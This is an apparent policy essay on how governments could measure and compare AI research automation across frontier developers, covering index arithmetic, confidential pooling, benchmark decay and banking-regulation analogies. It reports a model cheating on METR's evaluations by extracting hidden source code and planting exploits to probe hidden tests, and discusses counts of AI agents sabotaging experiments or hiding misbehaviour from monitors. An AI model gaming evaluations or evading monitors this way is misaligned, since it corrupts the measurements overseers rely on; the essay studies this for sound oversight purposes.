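Any system that compares companies also has to account for their incentives when they report progress. A leader may advertise its speed to attract investors, customers and staff. A company that has fallen behind may hide its figures, or exaggerate them to seem closer to the leader than it is. Any company may understate its progress if a high figure could draw regulators' attention.

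Developers have an incentive to understate their progress, because looking powerful can delay or interrupt a model's release. According to Fortune, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated its speed-up, which fits this incentive but doesn't show that the incentive was the reason.

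The evidence on boasting is weaker. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a tension between the calls for pacing and the money that companies are raising to build stronger models. Alberto mentions, but doesn't adopt, a cynical reading of Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. These are arguments about motive, and neither writer shows that a company inflated a figure.

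A company may also have ordinary reasons for not publishing a figure. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may be unable to publish its perplexity scores before 14 December because of restrictions that follow a share sale, and that it might face questions about why the scores weren't in its filing. If so, a regulator who treated every missing figure as a sign of concealment would misjudge this case.

A company's incentives can also change over time. Suppose Alder overstates its uplift by half while it is raising money, then understates it by a fifth a year later when Congress is considering new limits. If its true uplift doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 in that time, Alder would report 2.25 and then 2.4, a rise of only 7 percent. An audit would therefore still be needed even if companies were not compared with each other.

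### Would a published ranking feed the race?

If Birch learns that Alder has automated twice as much of its research, Birch's managers may automate faster and check less. Fist and colleagues make a related point, warning that competitive pressure could draw effort away from monitoring as rivals automate more of their research. This prediction about how companies would behave is plausible, but no developer has yet published an automation ranking that would test it.

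The perplexity case offers a little evidence in each direction. OpenAI admits that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Microsoft then released its own score, which made the industry more transparent, and immediately pointed out how close it was to an OpenAI model. The worry that any common number will turn into a scoreboard is therefore understandable. Every developer can already read scoreboards for models, but a ranking of automation would also give them a hint of which company was about to pull ahead, and perhaps of how.

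A regulator could avoid most of this by comparing the companies in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key government officials. Confidentiality would also weaken the incentive to boast, since investors wouldn't see the figures. Companies would still have an incentive to understate, because they would want to reassure the regulator.

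The regulator's behaviour could still reveal the ranking. If inspectors suddenly moved into Alder's offices and nobody else's, Birch would infer that Alder was ahead. Visiting every large developer on the same schedule would reduce that risk. Keeping the ranking secret would also prevent outside researchers from correcting it if it was wrong. The regulator could publish the direction of change at each company but not the levels, so the public would know which companies were speeding up but Birch wouldn't learn how far behind it was.

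## Can an industry total be built from figures that do not match?

A government can combine companies' mismatched figures into a fair measure of how fast automation is growing across the industry, as long as each company doesn't change its method. It can't use them to measure how much of the industry's research is done by AI. Because there are so few frontier developers, publishing either number could reveal what individual companies reported in confidence.

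### The proposal

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They name four promising measures and rate how sensitive each would be for a company.

| Measure | What companies would report | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff judgements of AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | High |
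| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing use | Computing power used for each activity, including internal AI agents | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Moderate |

None of these is an automation share like Anthropic's, though all except the incident count are meant as indirect signs of automation.

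Chan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pooling with another measure, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score. A lagging company may not want to publish its own figure, but an industry figure doesn't show who is behind. Pooling could also help with subversion incidents, since a total wouldn't damage confidence in any one company's products.

Pressure for such data is growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls current reporting "incomplete and uneven" and suggests that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants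 companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

The March paper's warning about adding up figures without standard protocols applies especially to measures that rest on subjective judgement, so the survey on high-stakes decisions is the riskiest of the four to pool. Incident counts also depend on how well each company monitors its agents, although they look more objective. Suppose the agents at one company make 50 subversion attempts a year and its monitors catch 40, while the agents at another make 100 and its monitors catch 10. The industry total is 50 caught attempts. If the second company installs better monitors and catches 80, the total rises to 120, even though the agents behave no worse.

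### Why growth can be pooled when levels can't

Automation shares raise the same difficulty, but simple arithmetic can remove part of it. At an invented company A, the share rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year. At company B, which defines AI-led work more loosely, it rises from 60 to 66 percent. The table also shows the result if B used a stricter definition that halved both figures.

| | First year | Second year | Growth factor |
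|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |
| B, loose definition | 60% | 66% | 1.10 |
| Average of A and B | 35% | 43% | 1.23 |
| B, strict definition | 30% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Average of A and B | 20% | 26.5% | 1.33 |

B's choice of definition changes the average's growth from 1.23 (loose) to 1.33 (strict), although the research at both companies is the same in either case. This happens because an average of levels weights each company's growth by its starting figure, so B has more influence when it counts more loosely. With the loose definition, B supplies 60 of the 70 starting points, so its slow growth counts for six-sevenths of the result, compared with three-quarters under the strict definition.

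Price statisticians have the same trouble when they average the prices of different goods. The UK Statistics Authority (2016) notes that a ratio of average prices, called the Dutot index, implicitly gives the greatest weight to the highest-priced product. Statisticians therefore usually keep it for goods that are much alike. The main alternative, which the economist William Stanley Jevons proposed in 1865, is the geometric mean of the growth factors. For two companies, this means multiplying the factors and taking the square root:

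*G* = (2.00 × 1.10)^(1/2) = 1.48

The result is 1.48 under either definition. Halving B's figures halves both the 60 and the 66, so B's growth factor doesn't change, just as a constant bias cancels out of a single company's trend. Diewert (2021), in *Elementary Indexes*, lists this property as the commensurability test. An index passes if changing the unit of measurement for any one item doesn't change the result. The test applies here because B's definition of AI-led work acts like a unit of measurement that only B uses. Jevons' index passes, while Dutot's fails.

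An ordinary average of the two growth factors, 1.55, would also be unaffected by B's definition, but it has an upward bias. If both shares fall back to their first-year values in the third year, the growth factors are 0.50 and 0.91, which average 0.70. Multiplying 1.55 by 0.70 gives about 1.09, so the index is up 9 percent even though both shares are back where they started. An index that uses the geometric mean returns to 1.

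The 1.48 figure describes growth at a typical company, not growth in AI's share of the industry's research. If A and B do equal amounts of research and the strict definition is the right one, AI's share of their combined work grew by a factor of 1.33. The geometric mean can't recover that number because it treats a rise from 10 to 20 percent the same as a rise from 40 to 80. Measuring AI's share of the industry's research still requires a common definition.

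A government could average levels if every company ran the same test. Sarma and colleagues suggest reporting the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete on benchmarks like METR's RE-Bench. But this would measure what the models can do, and companies may let them do much less.

### When pooled growth misleads

A company's bias no longer cancels out if it changes from year to year. If B loosens its definition in the second year and reports 72.6 percent instead of 66, the index rises from 1.48 to 1.56. Adding more companies reduces the effect of one company's error. In an index of five equally weighted companies, the same 10 percent overstatement at one of them would raise the result by only about 2 percent. But if all five use their own AI models as raters and switch in the same year to versions that give higher ratings, a 10 percent overstatement at each makes the index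 10 percent too high.

The index will flatten as companies approach full automation, because no share can exceed 100 percent. Pooling the share of work that people still do would make the definition matter again, because the bias would no longer multiply both years' figures by the same number. At B, that share falls from 40 to 34 percent under the loose definition, a drop of 15 percent, but from 70 to 67 percent under the strict one, a drop of about 4 percent.

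Starting shares near zero are just as much of a problem, and pooling only reduces it. Pooling Anthropic's rise to 26 percent with B's factor of 1.10 gives an index of 5.3 if Anthropic's share started at 1 percent, but 7.6 if it started at half a percent. If the share started at zero, the growth factor is undefined.

Growth factors also have to cover the same period, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures don't. A statistician could convert both to monthly rates, but this assumes steady growth. If most of one company's growth came in the first month, spreading it evenly over six months would overstate growth in the later months. The simplest remedy is for a government to set common reporting dates, which wouldn't require companies to change what they count.

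Companies that enter or leave badly distort an average of levels. If a third company joins A and B in the second year with a share of 5 percent, the average falls from 35 percent to about 30 percent, even though automation rose at both A and B. A growth index avoids this by using only companies that reported in both years, so the newcomer counts from its second report onwards. But the index misses whatever the newcomer automated before it joined, and whatever happens at a company after it stops reporting. Such a company could have stopped because its automation had just accelerated and it preferred not to disclose that.

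The same problem affects the tasks inside each company. Diewert describes a study of Finnish shop data on foods, drinks and detergents, in which researchers tried to match sales in 2000 with sales in 1998. They could match all sales when they compared broad product groups across the whole country, but only 62 percent by value when they compared individual products in individual shops. Similarly, a long, detailed list of research tasks compares like with like, but fewer of its entries will still describe real work a year or two later.

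### The weights have to match too

The index of 1.48 counts A and B equally. If B does nine-tenths of the industry's research, its slow growth should count for more, and a weighted geometric mean gives 1.17. If A does nine-tenths, the result is 1.88. The weights can therefore affect the index far more than B's definition did, and they only make sense if both companies measure the amount of research in the same way.

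Computing power is an obvious candidate, but some chips do more work in an hour than others. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours and chip type of every workload. An auditor would have to convert those chip-hours to a common unit. Suppose A and B each log 100,000 chip-hours, but A's chips do 2.5 times as much work in an hour. The conversion raises A's weight from 50 to 71 percent and the index from 1.48 to 1.69.

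Dean and Larsen think that companies under pressure could defeat a basic version of this logging, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that meant A could overstate its computing power by 6 percent, the equally weighted index would rise only from 1.48 to 1.50. Audited chip-hours would then be accurate enough to use as weights.

Deciding which chip-hours count as research is harder, as is deciding whether the weights should change when a company moves its chips to other work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent and uses more to serve customers. Suppose two equally large companies both start at 66 percent, and only one slows down. The automation share of the company that slows down stays the same, while the other's rises by half. With the original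 equal weights, the index is 1.22. With the new weights, it is 1.37, because the company that slowed down now counts for less. A reader could easily mistake the higher figure for faster automation across the industry. Keeping the weights fixed at their starting values for a few years would prevent the jump.

A simple average of companies' capital shares can misstate the industry's share because research budgets differ in size. If one company spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing and another spends $0.5 billion of $1 billion, their capital shares are 80 and 50 percent. The average is 65 percent, but together the two companies spend 77 percent of their budgets on computing. A government should therefore collect computing spending and total research budgets in dollars, then divide the industry total for computing by the industry total for research.

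### What a published total gives away

If there are only two companies, pooling their figures doesn't keep either one's figure private from the other. If a government publishes the index of 1.48, A can square it and divide by its own growth factor of 2.00 to learn that B's was 1.10. If the government publishes a sum instead, A only has to subtract its own figure to get B's.

Even with three developers in a published total, one can closely estimate another's figure. Suppose three developers use 900, 80 and 20 units of computing power for experiments that AI designs, and a government publishes the total of 1,000. The second developer can subtract its own 80 and learn that the largest uses at most 920, about 2 percent above the true figure.

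National statistical offices often have to publish totals for industries with very few companies. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) brings together the methods these offices use. Its chapter on business totals, *Magnitude tabular data* (sdctools), describes three common rules. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen) lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office. The percentages in the table are examples.

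| Rule | The office withholds a total if | Result for 900, 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than three companies contribute | Publish |
| Dominance | The largest company contributes more than 85 percent | Withhold |
| *p* percent | Everything outside the two largest adds up to less than 10 percent of the largest | Withhold, since 20 is less than 90 |

The dominance rule in this form can miss the case that most resembles frontier AI, in which the two leading companies have similar figures. In an example from sdctools, the total is 100,000 and the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither dominates, but the second can estimate the first's figure to within 2 percent by subtracting its own from the total. The chapter recommends the *p* percent rule because it catches this case, and tells offices to keep the chosen percentage secret.

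A total for the whole industry could still pass. If five developers contribute 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units, the second-largest can conclude only that the largest contributes at most 70, which is 75 percent above the true figure. Detailed breakdowns are more likely to fail because fewer companies contribute to each part. Withholding one part isn't enough if readers can calculate it from the rest. In another of the chapter's examples, an office publishes a total of 56,600 and two of its three parts, 47,600 and 8,002, so anyone can work out that the missing part is 998. The office therefore has to withhold a second part. Offices usually withhold details like these so they can publish the overall total, although some alter the figures slightly instead. METR had a similar problem at Anthropic, where some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

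A company that voluntarily publishes its own figure weakens the confidentiality that an industry average gives its competitors. If a government published the average automation share at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a common rule, and the first two also published their own shares under that rule, anyone could calculate Google's.

The standard dominance and *p* percent rules also need some adapting before they can protect a growth index. They assume that companies contribute positive amounts to a sum, but a growth index multiplies factors that may be above or below one. Suppose three companies' growth factors are 20, 1.1 and 1.0, which gives an index of 2.8. The second company can work out that the other two factors multiply to 20. If it has good reason to think that the third company's factor was 1.0, it can also work out the first company's.

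To build an industry total, someone has to see every company's figures. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One precaution under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but prevent one team from applying the same definition at two companies at once. A government office with a legal duty of confidentiality might be a better place to pool the figures.

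### One company accelerates and the rest stand still

Industry totals suit decisions about the industry as a whole. A legislature setting an inspectorate's budget could use the total number of subversion incidents, if companies' monitoring had not changed much. Total spending on each of people, experiments and AI labour would show whether companies as a group are replacing staff with computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues want data on how spending is divided among these to help estimate whether progress would speed up or fade once AI did all the research.

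A total is much less useful for finding the company that needs attention. Suppose the automation share triples at one of five companies and doesn't change at the other four. With equal weights, the growth index is 1.25, the same as if the share had risen by a quarter at all five. In the first case, a regulator should probably send inspectors to one company immediately, while in the second it might have time to prepare new rules for everyone.

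The first case is also more worrying for anyone concerned about power. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that existing checks, including those between companies, work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. If one developer pulled far ahead, an industry average would partly hide its lead.

A government could distinguish the two cases without naming the company by also reporting that the share rose by more than half at one company out of five. The regulator wouldn't need this detail, because it would already have each company's figures. But most legislators and the public would see only the published total, so without it they would miss the acceleration.

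## What does a common standard cost, and what does it cost to do without one?

A common standard for measuring automated AI research would take a lot of expert work to write and might be out of date within two years. It could also produce figures that look more exact than they are. Without a standard, companies choose which figures to publish and when to change their methods, and outsiders compare the results anyway. Bank regulators have run into both problems since 1988. They ended up letting banks use their own risk figures, but with crude limits that are the same for every bank.

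### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50 percent success rate. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

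| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

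All three rules have drawbacks. If an evaluator counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, a model gets no credit for tasks it might have been able to do honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

A common standard would have to choose one of these rules. If it chose METR's usual rule, officials would have read that Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The evaluator would have treated every developer the same, but two equally able models would get different scores if one cheated more.

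The score would also depend on how well the evaluator detects cheating. A model that cheats as often as another but hides it better would score higher, because the evaluator would record its undetected cheating as success. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a standard would have to specify those too.

METR could still answer the most important question. From other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. An official who received only the number 11.3 would have known less than one who received all three results and METR's reasons for distrusting them. A standard can reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to report how the result changes under other reasonable rules, but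 a threshold written as a single number would still force somebody to choose which result to use.

### How quickly a shared test wears out

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix real problems in the code of open-source software projects. Engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three assigned to each, and kept 500. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024), this ability was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomous models in OpenAI's safety framework. Other developers adopted the test, and a lawmaker looking for a common measure could reasonably have chosen it.

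OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that their problem descriptions had left out.

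The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the test, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left almost no room to measure real improvement. Because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests that let bad fixes pass.

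The models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This can happen without deliberate cheating because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. But a score becomes a weaker measure of skill as the model memorizes more.

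In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. A regulator who relied on this test would have seen progress slow, although METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up during some of those months.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. After auditing the benchmark, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The number of tasks found to be broken depended on who was checking. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while a pipeline that combined AI agents with a human researcher flagged 200.

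If a law had named either test, companies might still be reporting scores that the test's sponsor no longer trusted. Lawmakers could let an agency replace the test whenever it stopped being reliable. That would avoid the worst kind of lock-in, but each replacement would interrupt the trend in scores, and the agency would have to keep paying for new tests. Reviewing the candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 assessments, and the later audit took at least 828 more. Frontier developers can afford that work, but a government office might struggle to find enough qualified engineers to do it.

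Secret tests would stay useful longer, because developers couldn't train on the answers, even by accident. But outside researchers couldn't check them for flaws. OpenAI's auditors found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems, the tests and the models' attempts together.

Task lists for measuring automation would probably go out of date at least as fast as coding tests do. A law could keep companies reporting against an old list after their research had moved to other tasks.

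### Better figures may not end the argument

Toner and colleagues found that more data might not settle how fast automation will speed up AI progress. Participants in their workshop tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to contradict its view.

For example, AI models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict that better software would solve the problem.

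People could just as easily dispute what comparable automation shares mean. If AI's share of the research doubled at every large developer, those who expected fast progress would say that the automated work would help automate the rest. Those who expected slow progress could reply that companies had automated the tasks easiest to describe and check, and would soon run out of them.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from a standard, but a weak reason to do without one. The two groups disagree mainly about the future, and many decisions depend on what is happening now. For example, an official can ask whether people at a company still review most of what its agents produce without knowing whether progress will level off in 2028. The workshop's participants themselves agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable.

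A legal standard could also reduce what companies tell governments informally. Some participants with government experience praised AI companies' willingness to share information with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure requirements could give company lawyers more say over what staff pass on. A regulator might then get comparable figures every quarter but lose the informal conversations that explained them.

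### When companies choose what to report

Without a standard, a company can publish only its most flattering figures. Toner and colleagues describe companies' voluntary disclosures as patchy, partly because a company may select what it shares to support a story that attracts investment. A company can also stop reporting a measure. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, but it published its audit so that others could judge its reasons. Another company could drop an unwelcome figure without giving a reason.

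Changes in method are harder for outsiders to notice. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that developers have run even this shared test differently. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. This difference seems harmless, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

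A larger change came in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models during the test, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI announced the change, gave the new version its own number, retested key models and stopped showing the older results in its standard chart. If a developer made the same upgrade without announcing it, its newest model would look better than it was. OpenAI's apparent change in how it counted successful tasks between September and November is a milder case, because the company described its new figures but left readers to work out whether the old ones were comparable.

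Outside evaluators can catch some of this, though often under conditions the company sets. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

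People compare companies even when regulators are silent, as Naam's comparison of OpenAI and Google showed. Bank analysts did something similar for years with banks' reported risks, which is one reason regulators eventually tested how comparable those figures were.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require more capital from banks that take more risk. To calculate how much, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight based on its risk and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10 percent.

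The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, began in 1988 with a few broad weights that applied to every bank. The Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013) reports that banks' ratios were easy to compare, but critics could easily question what the comparisons meant because the weights were so crude. Banks also avoided high capital requirements by packaging loans into securities or moving them off their balance sheets.

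The Committee responded by trusting banks' own methods more. From 1996, banks could use their own models to calculate the risk of losses from market prices, if their supervisors approved. In 2004, the Committee extended this to credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. It expected the models to be more accurate and to leave fewer loopholes. But a bank with lower risk estimates now needed less capital, so it had a reason to choose a model that produced them. As a safeguard, the Committee required banks to manage their business with the same methods and inputs they used for regulation. This discourages gaming, because a bank that understates its risks to its regulator also misleads its own managers.

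By 2013, an investor who saw that a bank had low risk-weighted assets couldn't easily tell whether it held safe assets or used a lenient model. The Basel Committee tested this by asking banks to rate identical portfolios. The first exercise, described in its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), involved 15 banks and mostly simple trading positions, and the highest and lowest results differed substantially. The *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (December 2013) extended the exercise to more complex positions, for which Regulation Tomorrow reports that the results typically varied more.

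The most useful of the three exercises for this comparison concerned credit risk. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large international banks rated the same loans to governments, banks and companies. The Committee then estimated how much the differences in their ratings would change a capital ratio of 10 percent. The effect was less than one percentage point for 22 banks and as much as two points in either direction for the most extreme.

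Two identical banks could therefore report very different capital ratios if one calculated its risk-weighted assets at the lenient extreme and the other at the strict extreme. Suppose each has $10 billion of capital and the same loans. The lenient bank calculates risk-weighted assets of $83 billion and reports a ratio of 12 percent, while the strict one calculates $125 billion and reports 8 percent.

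The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky they were. Similarly, an AI company's figures can show the right trend in automation even if the share they give is wrong.

Banks' published figures still contained a lot of information, however. In a wider analysis of more than 100 banks, up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for credit came from real differences in what the banks owned. Investors had good reason to use the figures, but anyone who took them at face value would have misjudged some banks badly.

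The regulators had caused part of the inconsistency. In the first trading exercise, about a quarter of the variation in the main test portfolio came from multipliers that supervisors applied to individual banks' results. Supervisors typically didn't disclose such measures. Assessors inside AI companies could introduce the same kind of inconsistency.

Letting banks use their own models created a lot of work for banks and supervisors. The Committee's discussion paper says that a large bank may need hundreds of models to calculate its requirements, and that checking them occupies a fairly small pool of supervisors with the right expertise. The approach also didn't prevent lock-in, since in 2013 the banks with the most advanced models still had to do some calculations under the 1988 rules.

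Even so, the exercises helped before anyone changed the rules. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that supervisors and banks were already using the results to make the calculations more consistent. When the results showed that a bank had rated the same loans far more leniently than its peers, its supervisor could ask why.

### A crude limit underneath the models

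After the financial crisis, the Committee also introduced a limit that does not depend on the models, as a backstop to the risk-based rules. It set a minimum leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by the sum of its total assets and some other exposures. The ratio has no weights for risk, so a safe loan and a dangerous loan of the same size count equally.

Suppose a regulator requires capital equal to at least 10 percent of risk-weighted assets and at least 4 percent of total assets. A bank has $100 billion of assets, and its model gives risk-weighted assets of $30 billion. The risk-based rule requires $3 billion of capital, but the leverage rule requires $4 billion. If the bank switches to a more optimistic model that gives $20 billion, the risk-based requirement falls to $2 billion, but the bank still needs $4 billion.

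A crude measure can also be informative. In the discussion paper, the Basel Committee notes that some studies found simpler measures better than risk-based ones at separating the banks that failed or needed state support in the crisis from those that survived. The risk-based measures did worse in those studies even though they relied on models with far more detail about each bank's loans.

The other common limit is an output floor, which lets a bank use its own model's result unless that result falls below a set percentage of what a standard formula gives. The Committee later set the percentage at 72.5. The table shows the effect on two invented banks with $8 billion of capital each.

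| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets by the standard formula | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets by the bank's own model | $50 billion | $90 billion |
| Capital ratio without the floor | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| Risk-weighted assets with the floor | $72.5 billion | $90 billion |
| Capital ratio with the floor | 11.0% | 8.9% |

The floor shrinks the gap between the two ratios from seven points to two. If Bank A's model was lenient, the new figures are more comparable. But if Bank A had much safer loans, the floor has hidden a true difference. The Committee conceded this before it adopted the floor. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a lenient model, but an investor still can't tell whether Bank A's model was lenient or its loans were safer.

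Banks objected to the leverage ratio on similar grounds. Two industry groups, IIF and ISDA (2013), pointed out that a bank lending to highly rated home buyers could report the same leverage ratio as one lending to risky borrowers. They also warned that the ratio rewards banks for replacing safe assets with riskier ones that earn more. In the invented example above, the bank with $30 billion of risk-weighted assets could take on enough risk to raise that figure to $40 billion without needing more capital.

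They also disputed that the leverage ratio was simple, because banks need complex models to value some of the assets that go into it. They pointed out that two models can differ a lot on a given day but much less over several years, for instance because one reacts faster to market swings. Disagreement on one date therefore doesn't prove that anybody has manipulated a model.

The groups represented an industry that benefits from lower capital requirements, but these objections are mostly sound. They are reasons not to use the leverage ratio alone, which the groups feared some people wanted. IIF and ISDA supported keeping the risk-based rules together with a well-designed backstop.

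### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank risk has a true value that people can eventually observe, at least partly. If a model predicts that 1 percent of a bank's loans will fail and 3 percent do, either the model was too optimistic or the bank was unlucky, and more years of data will help show which. Researchers could test the simple measures against the complicated ones only because the financial crisis had revealed which banks were weak.

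Acceleration has no such test, because its true value depends on how fast a company would have progressed without AI, which nobody will ever observe. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's speed-up AI caused, and no later event will show who was right. Regulators therefore can't check, as they could for banks, whether a crude common measure works better than a company's own.

In the credit exercise, banks agreed most closely about loans to companies and least about loans to governments. The Basel Committee suggested that banks may have disagreed partly because the borrowers in the exercise rarely default, which leaves little data for estimates. AI developers have no such data for estimating acceleration, so their figures may differ too.

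Some other AI figures, such as success rates, are closer to the banking case because they can be partly checked against real results. If a company reports that its agents completed a task, an auditor can check whether the result works. Staff may also find bugs months later in code that an agent seemed to have finished. These checks can come late and don't cover every task.

Regulators also know that banks gain from underestimating risk, so a floor counters that incentive. AI companies can have an incentive to report too little automation or too much, and a floor would prevent only underreporting.

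Finally, bank rules change slowly. Eight years passed between the 1988 rules and the first use of banks' own models, and another eight before the Basel Committee extended their use to credit risk. SWE-bench Verified was useful for 18 months. An AI regulator that moved at the Committee's pace would still be consulting on a measure after researchers had abandoned it.

### When a rough common figure is better

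Whether a company's own figure or an outside assessor's is better depends on the decision. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each measure their own automation share, and the bias in each company's method stays within 5 percent of its usual level from year to year. Their definitions differ so much, though, that the same research could look three times as automated at one company as at the other. An outside assessor samples the work at both companies with a single rough method, which can be wrong by up to a quarter in either direction.

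| Question | Companies' own careful figures | Assessor's rough common figure |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has automated more? | Reliable only if the true shares differ by a factor of more than about 3.3 | Reliable if the true shares differ by a factor of more than about 1.7 |
| Has Alder's share gone up since last year? | A reported rise of 20 percent means a true rise of at least 8 percent | A reported rise of 20 percent could be a true fall of 28 percent |

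The assessor's figure is better for deciding which company to inspect first, and Alder's own figure is better for noticing a change at Alder. An average of the two would be worse for each purpose than the figure that suits it.

A rough common figure is more useful than a good private one when a decision depends on a difference between companies that is larger than the common figure's error. It is also more useful when a company has a reason to distort its own figure and nobody can check that figure before the decision. This was often true of banks' models, which is why a ratio that ignored risk could still be worth having. Otherwise a company's own figure is better, as long as its method stays the same and somebody can verify that it does.

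An assessor could estimate part of the error in an automation share with an agreement test like Anthropic's. Nobody can say how large the error in an acceleration figure is, so a common measure of acceleration could help an official decide which company to examine first but shouldn't be enough on its own to justify a burdensome duty.

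## Which parts of reporting could be common while the rest stays company-specific?

Companies could use the same names for research tasks, report the same few accounting figures and follow the same rules for changing their methods, while each still measures automation in its own way. Regulators could then trust the direction of each company's trend. To compare levels of automation between companies, they would also need an outside assessor who applies one rule at several of them.

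A hard case for all these arrangements is a company that changes its measure just before it reaches a threshold. Suppose a law requires companies to notify the regulator once their automation share reaches 1.5 times their declared baseline. A hypothetical developer, Alder, declares a baseline of 20 percent in January, so it must notify the regulator at 30 percent. In June it reports 28 percent. In July it stops counting a task as AI-led if a person corrected the AI more than once, and it reports 22 percent. Under the old counting rule it would have reported 31 percent. Alder may think the new rule is better, but the regulator gets no notification and sees what looks like a fall.

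### A shared list of tasks

The American database O*NET lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, its closest match to researchers at a frontier AI developer. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI points out that almost everything an AI engineer does could fit that description.

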